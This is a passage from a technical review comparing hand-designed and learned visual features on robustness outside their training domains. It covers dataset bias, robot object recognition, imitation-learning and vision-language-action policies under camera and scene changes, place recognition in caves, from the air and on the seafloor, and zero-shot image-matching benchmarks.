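For cars, DeCAF was better by every measure. Most of the gain came from one collection of real objects, where the classifier trained on toy cars scored 93.5 with DeCAF and about 25 with SIFT words. For cows, DeCAF more than doubled the average score on the other collections, but its $CD$ was much worse because the score on ETH80 itself rose by 62 points and the average elsewhere by only 3. The SIFT classifier had a small gap because it was poor at finding cows even on ETH80. On the other collections it was hardly better than chance, since a random ranking of 18 cows among 1,000 other pictures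 scores about 2.

The difference between the measures is even clearer for cow classifiers trained on MSRCORID, another of the four collections. With DeCAF, their average score on the other collections rose from 9.5 to 23.3, and the relative drop shrank from 82% to 76%. But $CD$ rose from 0.61 to 0.68 because the gap in points had grown.

Tommasi and colleagues concluded that DeCAF does not solve dataset bias, and that it sometimes captures details specific to a collection and then does worse than a less powerful feature. The first conclusion is well supported, and the second holds for some pairs of collections. Of the 24 scores for cars and cows on unfamiliar collections, 19 rose with DeCAF's fc6 features and five fell. Four of those five came from classifiers trained on SUN, a collection of whole scenes in which a picture with another label may also contain a car.

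Tommasi and colleagues provide other evidence that DeCAF captures such details. A classifier they trained to identify which collection a picture came from did much better with DeCAF than with SIFT words. A method designed to remove the bias between collections mostly improved results with SIFT words but worsened them with DeCAF, for which pooling all the training pictures worked better.

Part of the loss on new collections has little to do with the features. A cow classifier learns to separate cows from whatever else is in its training collection, and it may mistake the different things in another collection for cows. Tommasi and colleagues tested this by keeping the new collections' cows but taking the test pictures without cows from the training collection. For the DeCAF classifier trained on MSRCORID, the average score rose from 23.3 to 59.8. For the one trained on ETH80, it hardly changed,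 so that classifier was failing to recognise the new cows.

They also compared the features on 40 kinds of object shared by three larger collections. DeCAF more than doubled the accuracy for every pair of training and test collections, and the relative drops shrank. With DeCAF, a classifier trained on Caltech256, whose pictures often have a white background, reached 73.2% on Caltech256 but only 20.2% on SUN. With SIFT words, the figures were 25.2% and 9.4%.

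### What the iCub saw

These collections came mostly from photographers and the web. For *Real-world Object Recognition with Off-the-shelf Deep Conv Nets*, Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015) collected pictures from the cameras of the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. A person held up 28 objects one at a time and named each aloud, while the robot tracked the moving object and cropped the image around it. The team repeated this on four days, with separate training and test sessions each day.

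Unlike most later work on robot images, this study also tested older methods. On pictures from the same day as the training pictures, CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, was right 71 to 76% of the time, depending on the day. Fisher vectors, the best of the older methods, reached 42 to 47%, and a bag of visual words 35 to 45%. CaffeNet did better even though its features came from ImageNet, while the older methods had built their vocabularies from the robot's own pictures. The study did not include keypoint matching, which had done badly in the group's earlier work when the crops were imprecise.

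Even the network's accuracy could fall sharply from one day to another. When trained on 100 pictures of each object from the first day, the classifier reached 67.7% on that day's test pictures and 37.2% on the third day's, though it did as well on the fourth day as on the first. Training on 25 pictures of each object from each of the four days gave 68 to 73% on every day, which was better than training on 100 pictures from the test day alone.

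How the images were cropped also affected the results. A classifier trained and tested on whole images reached 50.6%, and one that used the robot's tight automatic crops reached 73.9%. Hand-drawn boxes raised this to 81.7%, but the classifier trained on them fell to 12.2% on the automatic crops, which were what the robot could actually produce.

Two years later, Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2017) published a larger study, *Are we done with object recognition?*, for which they recorded 200 objects, ten from each of 20 categories. They recorded each object in five sequences: turning in the image plane, turning in depth, moving nearer and farther, moving across different backgrounds, and doing all of these freely. Eleven of the categories also occur in the ImageNet contest, so they tested four trained networks on both sets of pictures. Accuracy was about 50 to 60% lower on the robot's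 pictures.

Training a new classifier on the networks' features, with nine objects of each category, raised accuracy on the tenth object to between 70 and 90%. Adding more pictures of the same mugs hardly improved recognition of a new mug, but spreading the same number of pictures over seven mugs instead of one raised accuracy by more than 20%. A robot can easily take thousands of pictures of one mug but seldom sees many different mugs, so it tends to collect the less useful kind of data.

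The networks' features were not very invariant to the objects' movements either. A classifier trained on one kind of movement did well on that kind but poorly on others, even when it was trained on changes of scale and tested on rotations in the image plane. Pasquale and colleagues made it easier to tell individual objects apart by first training the network further on sequences of other objects in motion. Ten pictures of a new object then worked at least as well as 150 had with the original features.

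### A robot on patrol

The iCub's teacher held each object up in front of the camera, but a robot working alone cannot rely on this help. In *Recognizing Objects In-the-wild*, Loghmani, Caputo and Vincze (2017) sent a wheeled robot on patrol past 153 objects from 51 categories, on different days and at different times of day. They moved the objects between rounds, so some were far away, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. They then trained five networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, on three kinds of images.

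| Training pictures | Test pictures | Average accuracy of five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Web | 93.8% |
| Web | Robot | 30.3% |
| Objects on a turntable | Robot | 28.1% |
| Robot | Robot | 47.6% |

Networks trained on the robot's own pictures reached only 47.6%, so most of the web-trained networks' fall from 93.8% to 30.3% seems to come from harder pictures, and only about 17 points from the change of domain. This division is rough because the robot's training pictures showed only two objects per category, while the web pictures showed many. The turntable pictures look more like the robot's than the web pictures do, but four of the five networks did slightly worse when trained on them, probably because the turntable pictures also show few different objects.

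Small images were the hardest to recognize. The best network trained on web pictures, a ResNet-50, correctly classified 23.0% of the smaller half of the object images, 27.3% of partly hidden objects and 55.8% of objects in clutter. Adding shrunken copies to the training pictures raised accuracy on the small images by only one point. The loss of detail in small images would presumably hurt hand-designed features too, but neither Loghmani and colleagues nor the 2017 iCub study tested any.

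### From recognition to movement

Most policies that control a robot from camera images learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the policy's network until it produces similar movements from similar images.

None of the studies of these policies described below included a policy with hand-designed features. They can show which changes hurt learned policies most and which remedies help, but they cannot show that robots became less robust when learned features replaced hand-designed ones. The nearest comparison is in grasp detection, where methods using learned features found good grasps on new objects more often than methods using hand-designed ones.

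In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a policy on a real robot, changing one factor at a time. The policy had learned from over 115,000 demonstrations and had to pick up a named object, such as a can or a bag of crisps, from the top of a cabinet.

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| New background | 88.9% |
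| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New distracting objects | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
| New camera direction | 45.8% |

There were few trials. The camera result, for instance, rests on 24 attempts, of which 11 succeeded. But the ranking was broadly the same in simulation. The researchers used the same patterned paper for the background and the table, so the pattern does not explain the large difference between those two rows. The demonstrations included many backgrounds, only three tables and a single camera direction, which fits the ranking well.

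Variety in the training data again made the biggest difference. About a third of the demonstrations came from the test setting, and the rest showed other tasks, such as opening a fridge. Without these other demonstrations, the policy did about as well in the original scene but much worse after most of the changes. In simulation, when Xie and colleagues raised the number of training environments from 5 to 100, the largest loss from any single change fell from about 40 points to under 10. Randomly cropping the training images helped with new camera directions and, to the researchers' surprise, with new table textures.

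### Choosing the image encoder

Robot laboratories can seldom collect 100,000 demonstrations, so they usually take an image encoder, a network already trained to turn images into features, and train only a small policy on top of it. In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 encoders on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave or hammering a nail. They then changed the lighting and textures or added distracting objects, and tested the policies without further training.

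Some of the encoders were designed for manipulation and trained on videos of people handling things. Two of these, R3M and VIP, did very well in the original scenes. After the changes, however, the best manipulation encoder ranked only seventh, and a model trained with ImageNet labels beat R3M. One manipulation encoder's success rate fell from 39.9% to 6.6%.

Six of the seven most robust encoders were vision transformers, a newer design than convolutional networks. In two of three pairs that differed only in design, the transformer was much more robust than the convolutional network, and in the third they were about equal. Among the transformers, the best predictor of robustness was how closely the network's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the image) matched the outlines of objects, which the encoders had not been trained to do. Accuracy on ImageNet and a preference for shape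 over texture were weak predictors of robustness among transformers, although shape preference correlated with robustness among the few convolutional networks tested.

Burns and colleagues tested the prediction on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver after they changed the screwdriver's position and the direction of the light. The policy whose encoder was better at following outlines succeeded in four of ten attempts. The policy whose encoder was designed for control never succeeded, because it could not locate the screwdriver. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the result agrees with the simulations.

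### LIBERO-Plus and the moved camera

Newer policies, called vision-language-action models, take a written instruction as well as images and produce movements. By 2025, several of these models succeeded in over 95% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with a robot arm. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models after changing the scene. The table shows the success rates of five, in per cent.

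| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| The same, without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |

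Moving the camera caused far more failures than changing the background, as on the real robot. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for some, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, but others doubled the camera's distance or moved it by up to 75 degrees around the scene. Changing the arm's starting position was about as harmful, reducing π0's success rate to 6.6%, but that is as much a problem of movement as of vision.

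A second camera on the robot's wrist helped greatly. It moves with the gripper, and Fei and colleagues changed only the outside camera's view. When they blacked out that view, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of trials. Changes in lighting reduced performance most in models without a wrist camera, such as OpenVLA.

Distracting objects reduced several models' performance only slightly, but moving the target object reduced it a lot. Fei and colleagues suspect that these models had partly memorised where the object usually stood. If so, even a perfect feature for recognising a bowl would not have prevented this drop.

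The two studies had different results when changes were combined. Xie and colleagues' robot did no worse with a new table texture and a new background (55.6%) than with the new texture alone (52.8%). Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes hurt performance more than one would predict from their separate effects. They tested a different model in a different simulator, so neither result can safely be treated as a general rule.

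### Why the camera matters so much

A policy has to convert a position in the image into a position in the room. If someone turns the camera, a cup that was in the middle of the image appears further left, and a policy that recognises the cup may still reach for the wrong place. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changes in lighting, background and image noise each lowered the model's success rate by less than two percentage points, but camera changes lowered it from 88.6% to 9.8%. The model's features were evidently robust to changes in appearance, so the failure probably came from converting the image into movement.

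*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) gives a similar explanation and proposes a remedy. Most policies express movements in fixed room coordinates, but its policy expresses them relative to a frame that it computes from the current view. This policy reached 69.7% after camera changes, 98.3% after lighting changes and 93.3% with new backgrounds.

Older systems usually kept this geometry separate from the features. Se, Lowe and Little's robot, for example, computed each landmark's 3D position from cameras whose arrangement was known. An engineer who moves a camera in such a system can measure its new position and leave the rest unchanged. Many learned policies may therefore have given up explicit geometry more than hand-designed features, although nobody has tested this by giving an older system the same tasks.

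Training data can replace much of that geometry. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, which raised its success rate after camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%. The same generator produced the training and test scenes, so the model had already trained on the kinds of change used in the test. The same training raised success with altered starting positions only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

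The official rules, as described in *DIVA* (2026), allow a policy to learn only from the original LIBERO demonstrations before it is tested on the 10,030 altered tasks. Overall scores have still risen quickly, from 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT in 2025 to 85.1% in *StellaVLA* (2026) and 87.8% in *ΔWAM* (2026). The system in *ΔWAM* succeeds in 94.1% of tasks with new backgrounds and 96.2% with new starting positions, but only 60.9% after camera changes, about 15 points behind the best competitor. StellaVLA, which also receives a demonstration of the task as input, scored 23.5 points higher than a comparable system after camera changes, but only 0.1 points higher when the objects had moved, because the positions in the demonstration no longer matched the scene.

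## Place recognition away from city streets

Engineers train most place-recognition networks on street photographs, because millions are available with GPS positions. These networks do much worse in caves, above farmland and on the seafloor, where robots also work but training images are scarce and the scenes look unlike city streets. It is less clear whether hand-designed features would do better there, because the broadest comparison of the two approaches covers only streets, campuses, interiors and a railway.

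### Ten methods on twelve datasets

In VPR-Bench, Zaffar and colleagues ran ten place recognition methods on twelve datasets. Seven use neural networks. The other three are CoHOG, DenseVLAD (which pools SIFT descriptors from a dense grid), and a plain HOG description of the whole image.

CoHOG needs no training. It picks the regions of an image with the most varied content (the highest entropy), describes each one with HOG, and compares it with every region of the other image. A doorway that has moved sideways in the picture can therefore still match.

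The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | What changes | DenseVLAD | CoHOG | HOG | NetVLAD | Best other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardens Point | day to night, sideways shift | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Tokyo 24/7 | day to night, new camera positions | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Pittsburgh | camera turned on the spot | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
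| Living Room | lighting, sideways shift | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| SPEDTest | season and weather | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Corridor | sideways shift | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Nordland | season | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

DenseVLAD beat NetVLAD on ten of the twelve datasets, tied on one, and lost on one by 0.01. A hand-designed method had or tied for the best score on eight of the twelve.

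CoHOG's results depended heavily on the kind of change between images. In the Pittsburgh test, the camera only turned on the spot and the light stayed the same, so CoHOG could compensate for the rotation by comparing regions. Plain HOG, which compares fixed positions, scored 0.01. In Tokyo, people took the query photographs from new positions, some of them at night, and each had to be matched against nearly 76,000 stored images. CoHOG tolerates sideways shifts but not such changes of perspective, and its score fell to 0.09.

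The networks did best on images like their training data. AMOSNet, which scored highest on SPEDTest, was trained on other images from fixed surveillance cameras, the kind used in that test. It also led on the Nordland railway dataset, but with a score of only 0.30, so no method handled that dataset well.

These scores can be high even when a method makes many wrong matches, because Zaffar and colleagues computed recall over the places it matched correctly, not over all the places it should have matched. A score of 1 means that every correct match had a higher similarity than every wrong one. HOG scored 1 on Living Room with 17 correct matches out of 32. On Tokyo 24/7, DenseVLAD's similarity scores separated correct from wrong matches better than NetVLAD's, but NetVLAD had the higher recall@N for most values of N. A robot that can check a shortlist with geometric verification might therefore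 do better with NetVLAD.

### New places and computing time

Zaffar and colleagues also tested whether the methods could detect new places. They mixed 200 Gardens Point queries with 200 railway pictures from Nordland, which had no match in the campus map. They measured how well each method's similarity scores separated the two groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

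They concluded that learned methods were clearly better at recognizing when a place was new. That is true in comparison with CoHOG, which scored 0.60, and HOG, which scored 0.31 and so tended to confuse new places with old ones. But DenseVLAD, which is also hand-designed, scored 0.82, tying for second place behind the network AP-GeM (0.87) and ahead of NetVLAD (0.77). The test was also rather easy, since a Norwegian railway looks little like a Brisbane campus. An unfamiliar corner of the same campus would be harder to identify as new.

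On one laptop processor, the hand-designed methods HOG and CoHOG took 0.007 and 0.06 seconds to describe an image, while NetVLAD took 3.71 seconds. A graphics card cut NetVLAD's time to 0.075 seconds, close to CoHOG's laptop time, but many small robots do not have one. DenseVLAD ran on another machine, so its time is not comparable.

The program then has to compare the new description with the stored ones. If it checks all $Z$ images in the map one by one, the total time is

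$$t = t_e + Z\,t_m,$$

where $t_e$ is the time to describe the query and $t_m$ the time for one comparison. CoHOG's comparison of all regions took 2.64 milliseconds, against 0.06 for NetVLAD's single vector. CoHOG is therefore faster overall only for maps of up to about 1,400 images. On the Tokyo map it would need about 200 seconds per query and NetVLAD about 8. CoHOG suits a robot that works in a few rooms much better than one that has to find its way around a city.

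### From streets to caves and farmland

VPR-Bench has no aerial or underwater images. Zaffar, Khaliq and colleagues had partly addressed the aerial gap in *Are State-of-the-art Visual Place Recognition Techniques any Good for Aerial Robotics?* (2019), which tested eight network-based methods. The pictures still showed a city street, in a Zurich shopping area, but someone had carried the camera on a four-metre rod to imitate a drone's movements. The methods struggled with the changes of viewpoint.

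In *AnyLoc*, Keetha, Mishra and colleagues (2023) compared methods on six structured datasets (a shopping mall, other interiors, a campus and city roads) and six unstructured ones. The unstructured ones include the corridor of an abandoned hospital, a cave, a hydrothermal vent on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, and pictures taken from aircraft.

CosPlace and MixVPR, two of the street-trained methods, were much newer than NetVLAD. CosPlace was trained on 40 million San Francisco images with known positions and headings, as a classifier that identifies which part of the city an image shows. MixVPR was trained on 530,000 images of 62,000 places around the world and uses additional trained layers to combine a convolutional network's feature maps.

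| Method | Training images | Recall@1, structured | Recall@1, unstructured | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetVLAD | Pittsburgh streets | 62.5 | 31.1 | 50% |
| CosPlace | San Francisco streets | 77.0 | 29.3 | 62% |
| MixVPR | streets in many cities | 83.9 | 33.2 | 60% |
| DINOv2, one vector per image | varied pictures without labels | 64.4 | 47.2 | 27% |
| AnyLoc (DINOv2 with VLAD) | varied pictures without labels | 86.5 | 65.0 | 25% |

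From NetVLAD to MixVPR, better designs and larger collections of street images added 21 points on structured datasets but only 2 on unstructured ones.

Unfamiliar scenery only partly explains the drop. In the cave and the hospital, the stored images and the queries were taken facing opposite directions, whereas the viewpoint changed less in the structured datasets. The averages therefore combine the effects of unfamiliar scenery and viewpoint change.

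The Nardo-Air dataset separates the two. It compares 71 pictures from a drone's downward-facing camera with satellite pictures of a grass airstrip and its surroundings. The drone's pictures were at right angles to the satellite ones, and Keetha and colleagues also tested a version with the drone's pictures rotated to match.

| Method | Recall@1, as taken | Recall@1, turned to match the map |
|---|---|---|
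| CosPlace | 0 | 91.6 |
| NetVLAD | 19.7 | 60.6 |
| MixVPR | 32.4 | 76.1 |
| AnyLoc | 76.1 | 85.9 |

CosPlace found no correct matches until the pictures were correctly oriented, and then it found more than AnyLoc. Before that, it had matched the queries to a handful of satellite pictures whose roads and fields ran in a similar direction. So its failure here came from rotation, which convolutional networks have no built-in tolerance for, and a compass could have prevented it.

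The unstructured average includes both versions of the drone test. Including the turned version raises CosPlace's average from 16.9 to 29.3, and AnyLoc's from 60.8 to 65.0. Rotation cannot fully explain the street-trained networks' losses. MixVPR did worst on VP-Air, a dataset covering about 100 kilometres of varied landscape, where it scored 10.3 and AnyLoc scored 66.7.

### A learned descriptor with hand-designed pooling

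AnyLoc is not trained for place recognition. It takes its features from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a large, selected collection of unlabelled pictures. The training is self-supervised, meaning that the task is built from the pictures themselves. Roughly, the network has to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, so it must encode what the crops have in common.

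The method then works as follows:

1. The transformer divides the image into small squares, 14 pixels on a side, and computes a vector for each. AnyLoc takes these vectors from a late layer, but not the last one, because the last layer gave worse results.
2. Before the robot is deployed, a program clusters such vectors from reference images into a vocabulary of 32 centres.
3. For a new image, the program pools the vectors with ordinary VLAD.
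4. With 1,536 numbers per vector and 32 centres, the result has 49,152 numbers, which the program compares with the stored descriptors.

The pooling step matters about as much as it did for earlier networks. DINOv2 produces a summary vector for the whole image, and replacing this vector with VLAD raised average recall@1 by 22 points on structured datasets and 18 on unstructured ones. NetVLAD's gradual assignment was less useful here, where nothing was trained. On the shopping mall images it reached 40.3, compared with 71.5 for VLAD's original rule.

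DINOv2 is also a very large model, which could have explained its advantage. To check this, Keetha and colleagues compared two transformers of the same size, both with VLAD pooling, one trained on CosPlace's street images and the other on DINOv2's varied images.

| Kind of place | Trained on streets | Trained by DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| City streets | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| Indoors | 68.5 | 77.0 |
| From the air | 38.4 | 53.6 |
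| Cave and hospital corridor | 37.5 | 60.2 |
| Underwater | 23.8 | 35.6 |

The two performed equally well on streets, but DINOv2's version did better everywhere else, by 9 to 23 points. This is the study's clearest evidence that the street-trained methods generalized so poorly more because of the choice of training images than because of the type of network.

AnyLoc needs some preparation for each kind of place, because its vocabulary has to suit the images from that kind of place. On aerial images, a vocabulary built from all twelve datasets gave an average recall@1 of 57.1, and one built only from aerial images gave 76.2. The aerial images need no labels, but someone has to obtain them before the robot sets off. FAB-MAP depended on its vocabulary in a similar way fifteen years earlier, when it mistook one place with iron railings for another.

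### On board a drone

The Nardo-Air images come from a project that also tested the method in flight. In *FoundLoc*, He, Cisneros and colleagues (2023) wanted a drone to find its position without satellite navigation, using a camera, motion sensors and stored satellite images. They kept the drone pointing north throughout, so rotation was not a problem.

On the benchmark pictures, NetVLAD reached a recall@1 of 42.3%. Further training on images from the same airfield raised that to 78.9%. AnyLoc reached 94.4% without that training, though its vocabulary included images from the airfield. The gap was wider in flight, where the retrained NetVLAD kept returning pictures from the centre of the map and the whole system failed.

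AnyLoc alone was not accurate enough either. Averaging the positions of its three best matches gave a mean error of 81 metres. He and his colleagues therefore discarded matches that lay far from the others and used the rest to correct a running estimate of the drone's movement. This reduced the mean error to 19 metres across flights in different seasons, weather and light. The satellite pictures were 40 metres apart, so even a correct match could be up to about 20 metres off.

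The drone's computer could not run the largest model, so He and colleagues used DINO, an older and much smaller one with 21 million weights. Even DINO took up more than 90% of the graphics processor to handle about two images a second. That rate was enough for a drone that flew at 10 metres per second and tracked its own movement between matches.

### The seafloor

AnyLoc's advantage was small underwater. In a test on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge with only 65 stored images and 101 queries, it scored 34.6, while NetVLAD and MixVPR both scored 25.7.

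Gorry, Fischer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Image-Based Relocalization and Alignment for Long-Term Monitoring of Dynamic Underwater Environments* that this was about 1% of the available images of the vent. When they used whole sequences, AnyLoc's recall@1 was 18.6 and MixVPR's was 19.2, while NetVLAD's fell to 5.2. The two studies compared different years and allowed different position errors, but a larger map also contains many more wrong images that could match by chance.

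MegaLoc, introduced by Gabriele Berton and Carlo Masone in 2025, scored highest in the larger test, with 33.7. Like AnyLoc, it starts from DINOv2, but it is then trained further on five datasets together. *Beyond Appearance* (2026) describes these as combining images for place recognition, landmark search and exact localisation. A trained pooling step replaces VLAD and produces 8,448 numbers instead of 49,152. MegaLoc took 49 milliseconds per query on a powerful graphics card, compared with 428 for AnyLoc.

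*Long-Term Visual Localization in Dynamic Benthic Environments* (Larsen and Pizarro, 2026) probably contains the hardest published test so far. An underwater vehicle repeatedly photographed five sites off Australia, each about 35 metres square, over periods of up to six years. The table shows recall@1 for five of the eight methods tested.

| Method | Dense coral | Coral and soft sediment | Rock and sand | Boulders | Rock reef |
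|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaLoc | 21.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 20.9 | 12.6 |
| AnyLoc | 24.9 | 7.4 | 10.0 | 21.4 | 10.1 |
| CosPlace | 13.8 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| MixVPR | 7.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| NetVLAD | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

All of these results are far above chance. On the dense coral, a typical query had 10 to 15 correct images among some 2,300, so a random guess would be right about 0.5% of the time. But even the best method was wrong three times out of four. MixVPR beat CosPlace on Keetha and colleagues' structured datasets but did worse at all of these sites, so the ranking of methods on city streets poorly predicts their ranking on the seafloor.

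Larsen and Pizarro mapped where MegaLoc succeeded. At the mixed site, it recognised many places over the coral but few over the soft sediment, except where there was a patch of seagrass. Bare sediment looks much the same from one square metre to the next, and what detail it has may not last until the next visit, so the images may lack the information that any descriptor, learned or hand-designed, would need to recognise a place.

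On the dense coral, MegaLoc's recall@10 fell from 59.5% after one year to 47.2% after two and 36.3% after three. Corals grow and die, and storms break them. The trend was weaker at other sites, and at one site recall rose slightly between the second and third years, so these figures don't give a general rate of decline.

Stricter scoring explains part of the contrast with older underwater results. Earlier tests mostly counted a match as correct if the two camera positions were close enough. Near the seafloor, cameras two metres apart may capture different patches of ground, especially if a boulder lies between them. Larsen and Pizarro instead estimated the patch that each image covers and required the patches to overlap. In one comparison of visits four years apart, MegaLoc's recall@10 was 30.8% by this rule and 41.8% by distance. NetVLAD's was 20.0% by overlap and 30.9% by distance, so the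 looser rule raised the weaker method's score by about half.

Geometric verification does not reliably fix such matches. Gorry and colleagues checked MegaLoc's shortlist with SuperPoint keypoints and kept only pairs that fitted a consistent transformation. On a coral site near Okinawa, 99% of the accepted matches were correct. On a seamount 885 metres down, only 22% were, although position data at that depth are rough and may have made some correct matches look wrong. Larsen and Pizarro suggest using several consecutive images instead of one, the idea that made SeqSLAM work on the Nordland railway.

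### Newer models and the missing SIFT baseline

Most current place-recognition models build on DINOv2. *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?* (2026) lists eleven methods, of which eight use DINOv2 and three use convolutional networks. Many of the eight still receive their final training on street images. Researchers still use Keetha and colleagues' cave, corridor, drone and seafloor datasets, as in *Beyond First-Order* (2026), but these datasets are small, so large gains on them are hard to interpret. *Beyond Appearance* reports that forests also remain difficult.

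The cave, aerial and underwater tests described here did not include SIFT, DenseVLAD or any other hand-designed descriptor among the methods they ranked. They show that the street-trained networks NetVLAD, CosPlace and MixVPR lose much of their accuracy away from streets, but not whether a robot would have done better with the older features.

The background literature tends to be unfavorable to the older features. *Multi-modal Loop Closure Detection with Foundation Models in Severely Unstructured Environments* (2025) states that SIFT, SURF and ORB tolerated changes of viewpoint and scale but struggled where there was little texture. This is plausible, since SIFT's detector discards faint blobs and most blobs on a smooth cave wall are faint. However, the statement summarizes earlier experience and is not supported by a measurement against modern networks.

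Hand-designed features have worked on the seafloor under easier conditions. Gorry and colleagues describe a system that used SURF to align pictures of a small coral reef taken ten months apart, and another that used SIFT to align an underwater vehicle's maps of the same area over twelve hours. Both could get a rough position from other sensors or a map, which makes the search much smaller. Their success therefore does not show that SIFT could find a place among thousands of images.

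DenseVLAD would be the most informative method to add. It does not need to find keypoints on smooth surfaces, and it outperformed NetVLAD on most of VPR-Bench. Like CosPlace, it would probably do poorly on the rotated drone images, because its patches are all upright. The comparison would be fairly easy to run, since the code, the drone images and the Mid-Atlantic vent images are all public.

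## Matching images and estimating pose outside the training domain

The place-recognition tests in caves, from the air and on the seafloor did not include SIFT, but several studies have compared it with learned methods at matching individual points in unfamiliar kinds of scene. Their results seem to contradict each other, partly because learned matchers differ greatly and partly because a few settings can determine which method does better.

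### From keypoints to dense matches

SIFT's pipeline finds keypoints, describes them and pairs up the most similar descriptors. SuperPoint, from 2018, uses a convolutional network for the first two steps. *Mismatched* (Bonilla, Di Vece and colleagues, 2024) describes how the network learns from pairs of images that a program makes by warping a single image. The warp determines where every point moves, so nobody has to label the matches.

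SuperGlue replaced nearest-neighbour search with a network that pairs keypoints across two images. Nearest-neighbour search considers each descriptor by itself, so it cannot tell one of ten identical windows from the others. Before comparing descriptors, SuperGlue updates each one with information about other keypoints, alternating several times between self-attention and cross-attention. Self-attention adds a weighted mixture of information about the other keypoints in the same image, including their positions, so a window's descriptor can also reflect the drainpipe to its left. Cross-attention adds a weighted mixture of information from the keypoints in the other image.

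LightGlue, SuperGlue's faster successor, has much the same structure. Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2026), in *LoMa*, who build on LightGlue, give the final step. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of keypoint $i$ in one image and keypoint $j$ in the other after all these exchanges, the match score is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{S_{kj}/\tau}} \cdot \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}/\tau}},$$

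where the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the score favours the best candidate. The program accepts a pair if neither keypoint has a better partner and $P_{ij}$ is at least 0.1.

Suppose ten identical windows each have a similarity of 5.0 with their true partner and 4.9 with each of the nine wrong ones. With $\tau = 1$, both fractions are about 0.11 and their product is 0.012, so the program rejects the match, as Lowe's ratio test would. If the exchange of information lowers the wrong similarities to 0, the product rises to 0.89 and the program accepts the match.

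LoFTR matches images without first detecting keypoints. It applies self- and cross-attention to coarse grids of features from both images, matches grid cells, and then refines the positions. This helps on a blank wall, where a detector may find no keypoints. Dense matchers such as DKM and RoMa estimate a match and a confidence value for every pixel.

All of these systems normally use RANSAC to compute the camera's motion from their matches, as a SIFT pipeline does. They therefore still provide the inlier count, from which Se and colleagues' robot could tell when it was lost.

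### Forty-six thousand pairs from twelve datasets

*GIM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to measure how well matchers work zero-shot, meaning on datasets they have not trained on. It contains about 46,000 image pairs from eight real and four simulated datasets, and the images in each pair share 10% to 50% of their content. The table gives the pose AUC at a 5-degree threshold, on average and for seven of the datasets. The SuperGlue and LoFTR results are for the versions trained on outdoor images.

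| Test images | RootSIFT | SuperGlue | LoFTR | DKM | DKM with 100 hours of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 31.8 | 31.2 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 51.2 |
| Aerial and wild scenes | 43.5 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 44.4 | 63.3 |
| Aerial and wild scenes, simulated | 43.9 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 55.7 | 61.6 |
| Single objects | 33.6 | 24.2 | 22.5 | 37.0 | 53.0 |
| Driving (KITTI) | 35.2 | 28.0 | 36.1 | 40.2 | 43.4 |
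| School and park | 48.7 | 59.3 | 60.1 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Driving, changed weather | 21.4 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Driving, night | 14.7 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 23.1 | 24.5 |

RootSIFT, the rescaled version of SIFT, was practically level with SuperGlue on average. (Its twelve listed scores average 32.6, which doesn't match the reported average, so the paper's table must contain a small error.) RootSIFT beat SuperGlue on five datasets, tied on one and lost on six. It led by about 14 points on both sets of aerial and wild scenes and by 7 on KITTI, but trailed by about 11 in the school and park and by 6 at night.

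The losses fit the Aachen test results on darkness. SIFT's leads on aerial images may come from its tolerance of rotation, though Shen and colleagues do not test this. Rotation tolerance does not explain the KITTI result, because the camera there sits upright on a car. SIFT's precise keypoint positions may help on KITTI, since small errors matter under a 5-degree limit.

In 2024, SIFT could perform as well as famous learned methods on unfamiliar scenes, but one learned method, DKM, already did better. DKM beat RootSIFT on all twelve datasets, although by less than a point on the real aerial scenes.

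### The wrong training set

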